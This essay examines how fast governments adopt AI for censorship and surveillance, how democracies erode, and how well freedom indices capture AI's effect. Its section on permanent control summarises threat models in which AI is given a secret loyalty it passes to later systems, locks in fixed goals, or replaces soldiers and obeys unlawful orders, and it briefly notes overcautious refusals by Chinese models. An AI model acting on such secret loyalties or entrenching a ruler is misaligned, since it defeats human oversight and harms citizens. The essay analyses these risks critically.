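Chinese officials can adopt a new model very quickly. DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that anyone could download, in January 2025. The documented uses followed in this order:

| Date in 2025 | Use | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| By 19 February | The public hotline in Liaoning province uses DeepSeek to analyse and answer requests | One month |
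| 4 March | Beijing's city government starts using it to advise businesses on registration and forms | Six weeks |
| Early March | 72 provincial and city governments have deployed it | Less than two months |
| By October | Police are testing it, mainly for drafting documents and other basic tasks | Nine months |

The Liaoning date comes from Global Times' *Chinese localities adopt DeepSeek as application of AI accelerates in China* (2025). The March figures come from Thome's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (2025). Thome took the count of 72 from a Chinese technology think tank.

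After R1's success, China's leaders urged local governments to speed up their use of AI across critical infrastructure, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI to help them make decisions* (2025) reported in February that officials were being urged for the first time to use a specific model when making decisions.

Most of these early uses had little to do with censorship. Guiyang, for example, began with a chatbot for questions about local administration, a hotline, and a system for dispatching emergency services. Shenzhen said it had tested the model thoroughly, and it kept staff available around the clock.

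Residents use the hotlines to complain, so software that sorts thousands of these private complaints could help the government recover some of the information it loses through censorship. The available reports don't show whether officials use the hotlines this way.

Police adoption seems to have been slower. Thome found no evidence in March 2025 that the government was using DeepSeek for surveillance or repression. Seven months later, in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) described police trials in which the model combined case data, wrote incident reports and advised officers, as well as its use in analysing surveillance video. But they concluded that most police applications were still pilots and that local forces relied heavily on human labour.

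Their evidence has weaknesses both for the claims about surveillance and for the more sceptical claim that police mostly use DeepSeek for basic tasks. Much of what they report about surveillance comes from articles in Chinese policing and security journals, written by people promoting the technology. For the sceptical claim, they cite a book published in 2024, before R1 existed, so it can support their point about human labour but not the one about DeepSeek.

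The dates in the table also show only roughly when models were adopted. Police may use a model secretly for months before anyone documents it, and a city may announce that it has "deployed" one when it has only put a chatbot on its website. The leaked dataset for political monitoring includes articles from as late as December 2024, which suggests that someone was using an LLM for this, or preparing to, about two years after ChatGPT came out. The work may have begun well before then.

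R1 was also unusually easy to adopt. Officials could download it for free, and using it showed support for a Chinese success. A system that needs new cameras, or records from several police departments, would take longer to set up, no matter how good the model was.

### Taking over institutions

Declines in democracy usually take years. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg asks thousands of experts to rate countries, then combines their ratings into scores from 0 to 1. It identifies "episodes" of decline, in which a country's score for electoral democracy drops by at least 0.1 in total.

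*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 countries that were in such an episode at the end of 2025. Based on the start years it gives, half of these declines had already lasted at least seven years, and only eight had lasted three years or less. All 44 were still under way, so their full lengths will be greater.

A conference abstract, *Disruption or Erosion?*, finds that when a democracy declines for more than five years, the decline differs significantly in form from shorter ones. It calls the longer declines erosion and the shorter ones disruption, of which military coups are the classic example. By the end of 2025, 28 of the 44 current declines had lasted more than five years.

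These scores cover courts, elections and civil rights as well as information, but the media are a common target. Governments had increased their censorship of the media in 32 of the 44 countries, and journalists and editors were censoring themselves more in 26.

Hungary, the standard example of a slow takeover, was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán came to power in 2010. His government gradually weakened the checks on its power, restricted the press and interfered with elections. Since 2018, eight years after Orbán took power, V-Dem has classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy, a country whose multiparty elections are not free and fair. Over the whole decline up to 2025, Hungary's score for liberal democracy fell by 0.45, the largest drop among the countries now in decline.

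Robert Fico returned as Slovakia's prime minister in October 2023, and his government effectively took control of the public broadcasters during 2024, less than 15 months after his return. But V-Dem still classed Slovakia as a democracy at the end of 2025, and controlling public broadcasters is much less than controlling everything that people can read or watch. Hungary and Slovakia therefore don't show that takeovers in general have become faster.

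Some countries have declined much faster overall. In the United States, the liberal democracy score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and most of the drop came in 2025. Nord and colleagues calculate that a comparable fall took more than four years under Orbán, eight years under Serbia's Aleksandar Vučić, and about a decade under both India's Narendra Modi and Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger one-year drop, and five of those drops followed military coups.

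The US score mainly reflects a loss of checks on the president, especially by Congress, though the score for freedom of expression also fell to its lowest level since the Second World War. V-Dem rates the quality of elections only in election years, so the 2025 score used its election ratings from 2024.

These changes can all be explained without AI. Hungary's takeover was well under way before LLMs existed. In Kuwait, another country with a recent sharp drop, the Emir dissolved the parliament in 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution. In El Salvador, a congress controlled by the president's party replaced supreme court judges and later abolished limits on presidential terms.

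Many countries have also recovered. The V-Dem Institute found that democracy returned after 54% of the breakdowns of the past 30 years. In most reversals since 1900 that followed a breakdown, the decline had turned around within about five years of its start, on average. This average covers only countries that recovered, so it doesn't show that opponents have just five years to act. To find out whether the chance of recovery falls after five years, researchers would also have to follow the countries that had not recovered by then.

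### Selling control abroad

Chinese companies have sold surveillance and filtering systems to many governments, but physical systems spread more slowly than software. Ryan and colleagues describe China as the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology. That ranking doesn't show how fast sales are growing or how many of the systems work.

Domestic unrest seems to increase demand for surveillance AI. Beraja and colleagues also found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy it from China, and more so in years when they had unrest. This suggests that a government can find a supplier within about a year of serious protests. Training staff and connecting the system to police records could take much longer.

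The best evidence on the spread of internet filters is a set of files leaked in September 2025 from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company founded in 2018. The files describe systems for Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Myanmar. That is four named countries in about seven years, much slower than DeepSeek, which spread to 72 governments in two months. One reason is that these filters need equipment inside telecoms companies' networks, so the buyer must be able to make those companies cooperate.

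Some of these sales replaced older systems. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that Pakistan had first used technology from Sandvine, a Canadian company, and switched to Geedge's in 2023. A count of Chinese sales therefore overstates how many governments have newly gained the ability to filter. Pakistan's switch also shows why export restrictions in one country may only delay a buyer that can find another supplier.

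The market for digital surveillance may now include more sellers. In *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, originally published by Global Voices, Dergacheva (2026) considers the ability to suppress any protest the main danger of AI under authoritarian governments. More sellers would make surveillance tools easier to buy, but a government's ability to suppress any protest also depends on its police and on how many people turn out.

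Downloadable models can spread between countries much faster than filters can. Any government can copy a new Chinese model within hours of its release, though it would still have to add most of its own restrictions.

### What slows governments down

A shortage of computing power limits some uses of AI more than others. Thome reports that many parts of China lack the computing infrastructure and energy to adopt AI quickly in government services. A lack of data centres doesn't fully explain the shortage. China announced more than 500 in the two years after it launched a national computing plan in 2022, and at least 150 were finished by the end of 2024, but many stood unused.

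Computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle to censoring text. At the prices assumed above, which include the use of the chips, a model could read 100 million posts a day for about 206,000 yuan. Analysing live video from millions of cameras would need far more computing power. Cheung and Lau also list limited computing power and a shortage of chips for training models among China's unsolved problems.

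Political judgement is harder to buy than software. Software can delete a post in seconds, but only after someone has decided that posts like it are forbidden. In the job advertisements Ryan and colleagues studied, the managers who turn changing guidelines into instructions for reviewers typically earn 10,000–20,000 yuan a month, about three times as much as the reviewers. After an unexpected event, a platform may have to wait for an order or guess, and faster software doesn't shorten the wait.

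Automation also takes more work when the rules keep changing. After each change, a company has to rewrite the model's instructions or retrain it, then check that the model hasn't started deleting harmless posts. LLMs help because a company can often change a written instruction in minutes, whereas an older classifier needs new labelled examples. Testing the new instruction takes longer, and a carelessly written one could affect every user at once.

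Disagreements within the state can also delay adoption. Cheung and Lau describe a debate in the Chinese military, where some powerful institutions back DeepSeek and others remain sceptical, partly because of data leaks and unreliable results. They don't report a similar dispute in the police. Iran's dispute over reconnecting shows that rivalry can affect even a policy that needs no new technology.

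Rivalry can also speed up adoption. Chinese cities started using DeepSeek before the central government had announced whether it would use the model itself. Nanchang branded its programme "DeepSeek + government affairs". Officials who want to impress their superiors have a reason to move first, though this may encourage announcements more than working systems.

Economic damage mainly limits the use of the crudest methods of control. A government that cuts the internet also cuts off online shops, banks and exporters. Deleting posts on a social media platform causes far less disruption. More accurate AI could reduce the economic damage by letting a government block individual messages or VPNs and leave everything else running, though Russia's filters are not yet that precise.

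### Can AI shorten the slowest step?

Taking over institutions is usually the slowest step, and there is little evidence that AI has shortened it. A government still needs a parliamentary majority to change a law, appointment powers to replace judges, and money or legal pressure to gain control of a newspaper. In the fastest cases, rulers used armed force, decrees or a compliant legislature.

AI could help indirectly, since cheap propaganda might help a party win the election that gives it these powers, and automated monitoring might reveal which journalists and judges are likely to resist. These effects would be hard to detect in V-Dem's scores, which record what happened to institutions but not which tools a government used. So far, documented influence campaigns have often failed to attract an audience, and known tests of police AI are too recent to have caused declines that began years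 earlier.

How much time opponents have depends on which step their government has reached. In a country like Slovakia, opponents can still use elections, courts and private media, and the next appointment or media law probably matters more to them than the next AI model. In China, the Communist Party controlled the courts and the press decades before LLMs existed, so no independent court or opposition party could delay the spread of DeepSeek. Two months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how fast a government can adopt a model when nobody can stop it, but a poor estimate of how fast a democracy could become like China.

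## Could more capable AI make the control permanent?

No AI system in use in 2026 could keep an authoritarian government in power permanently. A future one might, mainly by replacing the soldiers, police and officials every ruler depends on, who sometimes refuse to obey. This would work only if the AI reliably followed orders and rival states couldn't or wouldn't intervene.

### How authoritarian governments end

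George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* lists four ways a ruling group can fall: foreigners conquer it, the masses revolt because it governs badly, a strong and discontented middle group emerges, or the rulers lose confidence in themselves. The economist Bryan Caplan starts from this list in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, eds., 2008). The table divides the possibilities slightly further.

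| How a government ends | What AI would have to do to prevent it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass protest | Stop organisers early, or replace the forces that might refuse to shoot | Facial recognition probably reduces local protest in China, but people still do the shooting |
| Coup | Expose plotters and keep weapons out of their hands | AI can search messages, but officers command the weapons |
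| Split in the elite | Reveal hidden disagreement, or do the elite's work | AI drafts documents and answers hotlines |
| Succession | Identify loyal successors, or enforce a dead ruler's wishes | No system is known to do either reliably |
| Military defeat | Give the country a lasting lead over its rivals | The United States leads in AI, with China second |
| Economic failure | Produce enough wealth to pay supporters without the public's help | Governments still depend on people's work and taxes |

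These events often happen together. Unarmed protesters rarely defeat an army, for example, but they can win if its commanders abandon the ruler.

### Loyalty at the top

Caplan asks whether the main totalitarian governments, which tried to control almost every part of life, were bound to be short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, but only military defeat ended it. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while they starved millions of people. Both systems softened because of later leaders. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised farming, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that got out of control.

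Caplan therefore thinks that better surveillance of the public would not make such governments last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The greater danger to the regime was a senior official who secretly doubted the system, often after seeing that people in freer countries were richer and happier. In 2008, he suggested that brain scans, genetic screening or longer lives for leaders might one day remove this danger.

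In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warned that powerful AI could search people's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including those who never say so.

Screening a small elite for secret reformers is much easier than screening a whole population. Suppose that 200 officials are candidates for the top job, 20 of them secretly want reform, and a test correctly classifies 90% of reformers and 90% of loyal officials. It will flag 18 reformers and 18 loyal officials. The ruler can reject all 36 and still have 164 candidates, only two of them reformers. If the next leader is chosen at random from this group, the chance of getting a reformer falls from 10% to about 1%. Over ten such successions, the chance of getting at least one reformer falls from 65% to about 12%.

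It is far from clear that AI could detect hidden opinions that well. A government would need examples of secret reformers to train the test, and it may not learn who they were until they take power. Ambitious officials would also learn what the test measures. Some leaders may change their views later, and Caplan thinks Khrushchev's break with Stalinism was perhaps unforeseeable.

Caplan's evidence is limited, as he acknowledges, because there have been few totalitarian governments and the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as roughly one observation. The argument about succession also applies less to present-day China. Caplan calls China after Mao authoritarian rather than totalitarian, and thinks many authoritarian governments provide enough prosperity that comparisons with other countries do them little harm.

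Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider a more extreme possibility in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), in which AI makes succession unnecessary. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people. Their argument has four main steps:

1. The founders of an institution record their goals in an AI system, which can work out what they would have wanted in new situations.
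2. The system keeps many identical copies of those goals, so it can detect and repair any change.
3. AI systems that share the goals run the government, the police and the army, so nobody has to persuade each new generation to stay loyal.
4. The institution becomes strong enough to stop any rival from disrupting it.

"AGI and Lock-In" concludes that an institution run by advanced AI could pursue fixed goals for millions of years. The paper argues that this is technically possible, not that anyone will do it. Such an institution would need to copy data almost perfectly, which computers can already do. It would also need two things that are harder to achieve: AI that can do nearly all the work of a state, and a way to make sure the AI has the intended goals. Developers can't yet control even chatbots that precisely, as the needless refusals of Chinese models show.

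### Soldiers who can refuse

On 9 October 1989, police and soldiers were waiting for marchers in Leipzig but didn't attack them, and the crowds grew over the following weeks. Amodei argues that every existing autocracy is constrained by its need for people to carry out its orders, since there are limits to what most people will do. His later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns that an automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse.

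Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who attempt a coup have usually needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse or warn others. AI could reduce that need in three ways:

- A head of state could deploy military AI that is loyal to one person instead of to the law.
- Somebody involved in building AI could give it a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to later systems that it helps to build.
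- A small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it for planning, hacking and persuasion.

Such AI would make it harder for officers to rebel against a dictator, but an engineer or general who controlled it might replace the dictator with very little help. Citizens might notice no difference, because the new ruler could keep the old censorship.

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that drone warfare was not yet fully autonomous. He expects AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" if current trends continue for another year or two. Even if he is right about the software, a drone army would need factories, power, transport and repairs. Until machines do those jobs too, the people who do them can refuse. AI is much closer to replacing office workers than people who do physical work. For example, a police force that uses DeepSeek to write its reports still needs officers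 to make arrests.

Amodei's company sells AI to the US government and would benefit from the restrictions he recommends on Chinese competitors, which is a reason for caution about his policy advice. But he also says democratic governments and AI companies might misuse AI, so his argument isn't only about China.

A ruler who replaced soldiers with AI would also face a new risk of disobedience. Copies of one model share its faults, so a mistake in training or a successful hack could affect a whole force at once. DeepSeek's refusals to analyse some Chinese legal documents are a mild version of this problem. Amodei himself thinks serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far away. A cautious ruler might therefore keep people in charge of the machines, and those people could still refuse orders. But if the machines did disobey, that wouldn't necessarily free anyone.

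Internet shutdowns need fewer loyal people than shootings do, but the people in charge still have to agree on them. Iran's wartime shutdown ended after a public dispute among its institutions. AI might replace the technicians who run the filters, but it wouldn't settle a dispute like that.

Opponents can use AI too. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to have the advantage at first, because advanced surveillance is expensive and needs central coordination, but they expect citizens to respond by learning how the systems work and acquiring better tools. The political scientist Ian Bremmer (2025), in an essay for Project Syndicate, is less optimistic. He thinks AI could make closed political systems more stable than open ones unless open-source models prevail, and mentions one that engineers and activists in Taiwan are building on DeepSeek.

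Amodei replies that only comparably powerful AI can counter powerful AI, and that ordinary people won't have it. His argument is convincing for drones and hacking, where the side with more computing power has a large advantage, but less so for access to information. A small model on a laptop can translate a foreign news report or help a programmer improve a VPN, even if the government's model is more capable.

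### Rival states

Freer countries are the main safeguard in Caplan's account. They give officials in a totalitarian state something to compare it with, and they will overtake it if it cuts itself off. His worst case is therefore a totalitarian world government, which could stagnate without falling behind anyone. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, he gave a 5% chance that one would arise within the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. But in a 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that worried him. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the risk much lower, because most long-lasting totalitarian governments would not last forever. Part of the disagreement is about whether 1,000 years counts as permanent. Neither estimate rests on data that could settle the question.

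Amodei thinks AI could remove this safeguard. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leading country might get too far ahead for others ever to catch up. Nuclear weapons might not deter it, because AI could perhaps find hidden submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. Even if several powers kept pace with one another, each could still use AI to repress its own population.

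He therefore wants democracies to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which he believes is several years behind in mass-producing the best chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also argues that the United States and its allies have limited time to act. That deadline concerns who will have the most powerful AI, not how long there is to help people in China get around censorship. A shortage of chips would do little to stop the censorship of text.

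Neither foreign pressure nor economic failure reliably removes a government. Iran's government was still in power months after the United States and Israel attacked the country, and Stalin and Mao both stayed in power through famines. Economic failure becomes dangerous to a ruler who can no longer pay soldiers and officials. If machines eventually produced most of a country's wealth, a ruler could pay soldiers and officials without needing the public's work or taxes, much as some governments now do with oil.

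### Bangladesh and the Gambia

Sheikh Hasina governed Bangladesh for more than a decade with extensive censorship and surveillance. In July 2024, during protests started by students, her government cut off the internet and security forces killed hundreds of people. Reuters reported that army commanders then decided their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Hasina fled the country on 5 August. Vesteinsson reports that Bangladesh has since made the largest gain in internet freedom of any country in Freedom House's review for two years in a row.

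The interim government that replaced Hasina kept some of the old methods. It introduced a new cybersecurity law that dropped several speech offences, but in May 2025 it used an anti-terrorism law to ban all activities of her party, the Awami League, including those online. A new government inherits the old one's laws, equipment and staff, and may be tempted to use them against its predecessors.

Yahya Jammeh, who took power in the Gambia in a 1994 coup, lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave office. Neighbouring countries sent troops, the Gambian army did not defend him, and he went into exile the following month. Internet freedom has improved steadily since.

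In both countries, soldiers made decisions that AI might one day make instead. Neither ruler had machines that could do the soldiers' work, so these cases can't refute the argument that AI could make control permanent. But they are evidence against the claim that years of censorship and surveillance are enough to make control irreversible. They can't show how often rulers fall, because the ruler fell in both.

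### Getting around the newest blocks

While a repressive government stays in power, access to outside information depends on circumvention tools. In Iran and Russia, these tools have mostly kept up with filters that try to recognise VPNs. A developer needs only one working way to disguise VPN traffic, whereas the censor has to detect it without also blocking banks and shops. AI can help censors find patterns in the traffic, but it can also help developers write and test new disguises.

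A whitelist takes away the developers' advantage, because the censor no longer has to recognise disguised traffic. Most ordinary VPNs then fail, and people need a satellite link or shared access to someone else's privileged connection. Iran's government has jammed Starlink's signals, and Vesteinsson reports that one man died after he was violently arrested for allegedly owning a terminal.

In 2026 the research group RKS Global found that many mainstream Russian services were also checking users for signs of VPN traffic. These checks don't need AI. An app may be able to see that a phone has a VPN switched on, or that the connection comes from a foreign address, so a banking app can detect a VPN even when the user has disguised the traffic from the internet provider. Some people may have to switch off the VPN whenever they use such an app, or keep a second phone.

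Circumvention tools also need steady funding. If servers and bandwidth cost one US cent per gigabyte, a free VPN with 10 million users who each transfer 10 gigabytes a month would need $1 million a month before paying any programmers. If a funder halves its grant, the developer may have to turn people away, slow the service or release fewer updates. A cut does the most damage during a crisis, when demand can multiply within a day and users in a country under sanctions may have no way to pay.

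This funding is vulnerable to political decisions. In March 2025 the US Agency for Global Media tried to end its grant to the Open Technology Fund, which supports many of these tools, and the fund went to court to keep it. Vesteinsson calls for more investment in such technology. According to the technology site The Decoder, Amodei believes democracies could use AI to provide information channels that autocracies lack the technical ability to block. Any such channel would still need a physical route into the country, because no software can send data through a cable the government has switched off.

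### Months, years or decades

A government could take control of almost all connections to the outside world within months if international traffic passes through a few companies that obey the state and the government accepts the damage to trade. This wouldn't require any progress in AI. Iran has already done it, and Kyrgyzstan now has a suitable gateway. Satellite terminals and VPNs would help most if people already had them when the block began. The control is severe but fairly easy to reverse, since the same officials can order the connections restored.

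A government that already controls the police and courts could make organised opposition much rarer over several years, perhaps by the early 2030s. It would need AI that can assess files and messages about as well as a junior officer, enough chips, data that its agencies share and don't distort too badly, and a public that tolerates the system's mistakes. The AI is probably the easiest of these to obtain. Protests would be less common and harder to predict, but a mutiny, a reforming successor or a foreign rival could still end the government. This is the more likely of the two scenarios that depend on AI, and China is the most likely place for it. It would normally take longer in a democracy, because the government would first have to weaken the institutions that restrain it.

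Entrenchment that lasts for decades would require four further things. AI would have to do the work of soldiers, technicians and officials, and it would have to obey the ruler reliably. The government would have to solve the problem of succession, and there would have to be no rival state both able and willing to intervene. If these were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four would be about 6%. At 80% each it would be 41%, and at 20% each it would be 0.2%. They aren't independent, because a large advance in AI could make several of them more likely at once. The true chance could therefore be higher than their product, though more capable AI isn't necessarily more obedient.

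The conditions for such a government could exist long before anyone knew whether it would last. If Amodei's forecast is right, the necessary software might be available by 2028. The timing would then depend on how quickly governments built the machines and replaced soldiers and police with them. Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and giving a court or legal panel the power to switch them off. Such rules could work in countries with independent courts, but in China only the Communist Party's leaders could impose a similar limit. They have a reason to do so, because a single leader with an obedient army of machines would no longer need the rest of them.

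## How well do existing indices measure the change?

Existing indices record shutdowns, blocked websites and arrests fairly well, but none can measure how much AI has added to a government's control. China, which has the largest documented system of AI censorship, already scores so low that its score can barely fall. The best-known index of internet freedom also covered only 38 countries in 2026, down from 72 a year earlier.

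### How the main measures work

Freedom House's annual Freedom on the Net report rates countries from 0 (least free) to 100. *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* lists 21 questions, with nearly 100 subquestions to guide scorers. Obstacles to access count for 25 points, limits on content for 35, and violations of users' rights for 40. Countries with 70 points or more are "Free", and those with fewer than 40 are "Not Free".

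The 2026 edition covers June 2025 to May 2026. Vesteinsson reports that conditions got worse in 16 of the 38 countries and better in 8, and that global internet freedom declined for the 16th year in a row. Iran had the largest decline and joined China and Myanmar at the bottom.

V-Dem also asks its experts separate questions about how often a government blocks political websites, how often it shuts down the internet, and how far it censors political posts on social media. Experts choose from five levels, and a statistical model adjusts for differences in how strictly they rate. V-Dem's latest report found that censorship increased in most declining democracies, but that finding concerns the media in general.

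Network measurements depend much less on opinion. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) provides an app that volunteers run on their phones and computers. The app tries to open a list of websites, and OONI compares the results with those from an uncensored connection. If a site fails only on the volunteer's network, someone may be blocking it. OONI usually publishes the results within hours.

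Such tests find blocked websites but not deleted posts, and their results depend on where the volunteers are. Freedom House's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025) cites research that some provincial authorities in China were blocking content on up to ten times the scale of the national firewall. Tests run only in Beijing would miss this. Projects also get different totals, probably because they test different lists of sites. Freedom House's 2024 report on China cites one project that found over 200,000 blocked domains and another that found over 100,000 blocked websites.

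A government can also mislead automatic monitors. For example, a monitor that checked only whether Iran's network addresses were visible from abroad would have missed the January shutdown.

Access Now, a digital rights group, counts deliberate internet shutdowns with partner organisations around the world. It counts local and national shutdowns alike, which put India far ahead of Iran in 2025, so its totals would make no sense as a ranking of repression.

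### Which questions AI could affect

Freedom on the Net has no separate score for AI. Freedom House made AI and repression the theme of its 2023 edition, but it spreads the evidence across questions that also cover older methods. AI could plausibly affect at least eight of these questions. The last column gives China's points in the 2024 edition, which was the last edition with a full report on each country.

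| Question about | Points available | What AI could change | China, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking and filtering | 6 | Filters detect more VPNs | 0 |
| Forced deletion | 4 | Platforms remove posts within seconds | 0 |
| Fairness of the restrictions | 4 | Laws make chatbots withhold information | 0 |
| Self-censorship | 4 | People fear automatic monitoring | 0 |
| Manipulation | 4 | Officials generate posts in bulk | 0 |
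| Diversity and reliability | 4 | Chatbots give slanted answers | 1 |
| Organising online | 6 | Police find organisers sooner | 1 |
| State surveillance | 6 | Software reads everyone's posts | 0 |

China had only two of the 38 points available on these questions. The 2024 report describes chatbot censorship and automated deletion in some detail, but neither could lower a score that was already zero. Dozens of local governments then adopted DeepSeek, and the national standard for censoring chatbots came into force. China's 2026 totals for access, content and users' rights were still 7, 2 and 0, according to Freedom House's profile of the country.

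Only two of the 21 questions in Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net* index mention AI by name. The surveillance question already mentioned it in *Freedom on the Net 2024 Methodology Questions* (2025). Freedom House has since added generative AI to the question about the fairness of restrictions, in a subquestion on laws that require companies to limit access to information.

Even in a country with points to lose, AI might not change the score much. Suppose a government has 3 of the 6 points for surveillance because police employ 200 people to read social media. It then buys an LLM that can read every public post. Only one of the nine subquestions on surveillance is about AI. The scorer might take off a point, or decide that the police were already monitoring public posts and leave the score unchanged. If the country's total fell from 50 to 49, a reader who saw only the total couldn't tell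 whether the LLM or a new tax on news websites caused the drop.

The long-term trend doesn't isolate AI's effect either. Scores on the question about manipulation declined the most consistently worldwide over the index's first 15 years, and most of that decline came before chatbots. Scores on Freedom House's broader index of political rights and civil liberties have been falling for even longer. Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline, These Basic Freedoms Have Been Hit* (2026) reports that the average score for personal expression fell by 17% over two decades.

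### The bottom of the scale

Iran's score fell from 13 to 9, according to Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster. It lost only four points in a year of mass killings and two nationwide shutdowns. The United States had lost three points in the previous edition, partly because the government detained foreign nationals over their online posts. The one-point difference understates how much worse Iran's year was, because Iran started with only 13 points.

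Myanmar's score has also responded little to change. Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar’s internet now as restrictive as China’s* reported that it fell from 10 to 9 in the 2024 edition, after the military's campaign against VPNs. A year later it was still 9, although Freedom House's *Myanmar freedom on the net 2025* (2025) described new filtering equipment that had moved the country from "basic to advanced digital repression". The index therefore missed the kind of change that matters most here, a harsh government acquiring better tools.

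Countries with the same low score can also have very different systems. In 2024, five of China's nine points were for its internet infrastructure, because most people had fast and reliable connections. Those connections also carry the platforms and chatbots that the government censors. V-Dem's questions have a similar limit. Once experts agree that a government blocks political websites "extremely often", they have no lower level to choose.

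### When better control looks like more freedom

AI could even raise a country's score. If a government that cuts off mobile internet during every large protest bought software that could find and block only the organisers' messages, it would no longer need the shutdowns. It could then gain points for connectivity, and Access Now would count fewer shutdowns, although the organisers would be no freer. If police used AI to stop protests before they began, there might also be fewer arrests and beatings to record.

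China may already illustrate part of this. Freedom House's 2024 report says that the authorities have cut internet access in response to particular events but have relied more on other kinds of censorship in recent years. A fall in shutdowns is therefore ambiguous unless other evidence shows that people can speak more freely. The shift toward other kinds of censorship doesn't show that AI made the difference, since the Great Firewall and the laws on platforms are much older.

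Bangladesh provides such evidence. After protesters forced out the government that used to order internet shutdowns, the country had its first year without one since 2016. Even so, Vesteinsson reports that more than 280 journalists faced politically motivated charges as of May 2026.

### Late results and unseen refusals

Freedom House published its 2026 edition on 22 October. A restriction that began in early June 2025 took almost 17 months to appear in the index, while one from late May 2026 took about five. V-Dem normally publishes each calendar year's data the following March. Both indices are fast enough to track a takeover as slow as Hungary's, but too slow to warn of a new use of AI that spreads as quickly as DeepSeek did among Chinese local governments.

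Chatbot censorship is harder to measure than website blocking because only the user sees a refusal or an evasive answer, and they may not recognise it as censorship. Detecting it requires sending many models the same requests in several languages and repeating the test whenever a company updates a model, which none of the four measures above does.

Country scores are also poorly suited to chatbots. If a US model refuses to help an Australian write a flyer against the king of Thailand, it is unclear whether Australia, Thailand or the United States should lose a point. Freedom House considers what technology companies do as well as what governments do, so it could count the refusal against Australia, where the user lives. But the model may refuse the same request in every country, in which case the refusals would barely affect how countries compare.

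### The 34 missing countries

Freedom House paused coverage of 34 countries in 2026. The US government had long provided much of the funding for Freedom on the Net but withdrew it in 2025. The project's current funders include the Dutch foreign ministry and Google, according to *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026).

The smaller sample in 2026 makes simple comparisons with earlier years misleading. The number of countries where conditions worsened fell from 27 in 2025 to 16 in 2026, but their share of the countries covered rose from 38% to 42%. Neither figure can show whether the decline sped up, because Freedom House did not choose the 38 countries at random. It chose them to cover a range of regions, political systems and types of control. To find out whether the decline sped up, we would have to compare the same 38 countries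 in both years.

The overall direction is probably right. The missing 34 countries would have needed at least nine more improvements than declines for improvements to lead across all 72. But a year earlier, the full list had ten more declines than improvements. Other totals are less reliable. Hendrix and Jahangir report that only 9.1% of the world's internet users live in countries rated Free, but a free country that Freedom House no longer assesses can't count towards that share.

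The 38 countries that Freedom House's index now covers have about 71% of the world's internet users, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*. The 72 countries covered the year before had 89%, a difference of roughly a billion people. A government in one of the dropped countries could now take over its internet gateways or start censoring chatbots without any effect on the index. Journalists might still report it, but Freedom House would have no new score to compare with the previous year's.

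Freedom House also gets less outside help with the countries it still covers. Until 2024, at least one outside researcher or organisation wrote a full report on each country and proposed scores, which other researchers then challenged at regional meetings. Since 2025, staff have done the research and scoring, and outside experts have checked only some of the work. This may be enough to catch a national blackout, but early signs, such as a police contract or a new rule in a local language, are more likely to escape notice. Freedom House now publishes only short country reports, which makes it harder for outsiders to check why a score changed or stayed the same.

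### Are the experts too pessimistic?

Political scientists disagree about whether experts exaggerate the decline of democracy. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective indicators show little global decline over the past decade. Their indicators included how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists are jailed or killed. They suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic as talk of democratic decline spread. But they acknowledged that leaders may be undermining democracy in ways their indicators miss.

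In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues replied for V-Dem that the objective indicators cover only part of democracy and also depend on researchers' judgement about what to count. They found little evidence that V-Dem's experts had become harsher over time. Their argument about the limits of counting is persuasive. For example, the number of jailed journalists can fall because other journalists have stopped criticising the government. It is harder to rule out that experts are too pessimistic about the countries most in the news.

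Little and Meng's criticism applies only weakly to shutdowns and blocked websites, because measurements of internet traffic don't depend on anyone's mood. Arrests are also fairly easy to verify. Freedom House found that people in at least 57 of 72 countries were arrested or imprisoned for what they said online in the year to May 2025. That was the highest number of countries it had recorded, though better reporting could explain some of the increase.

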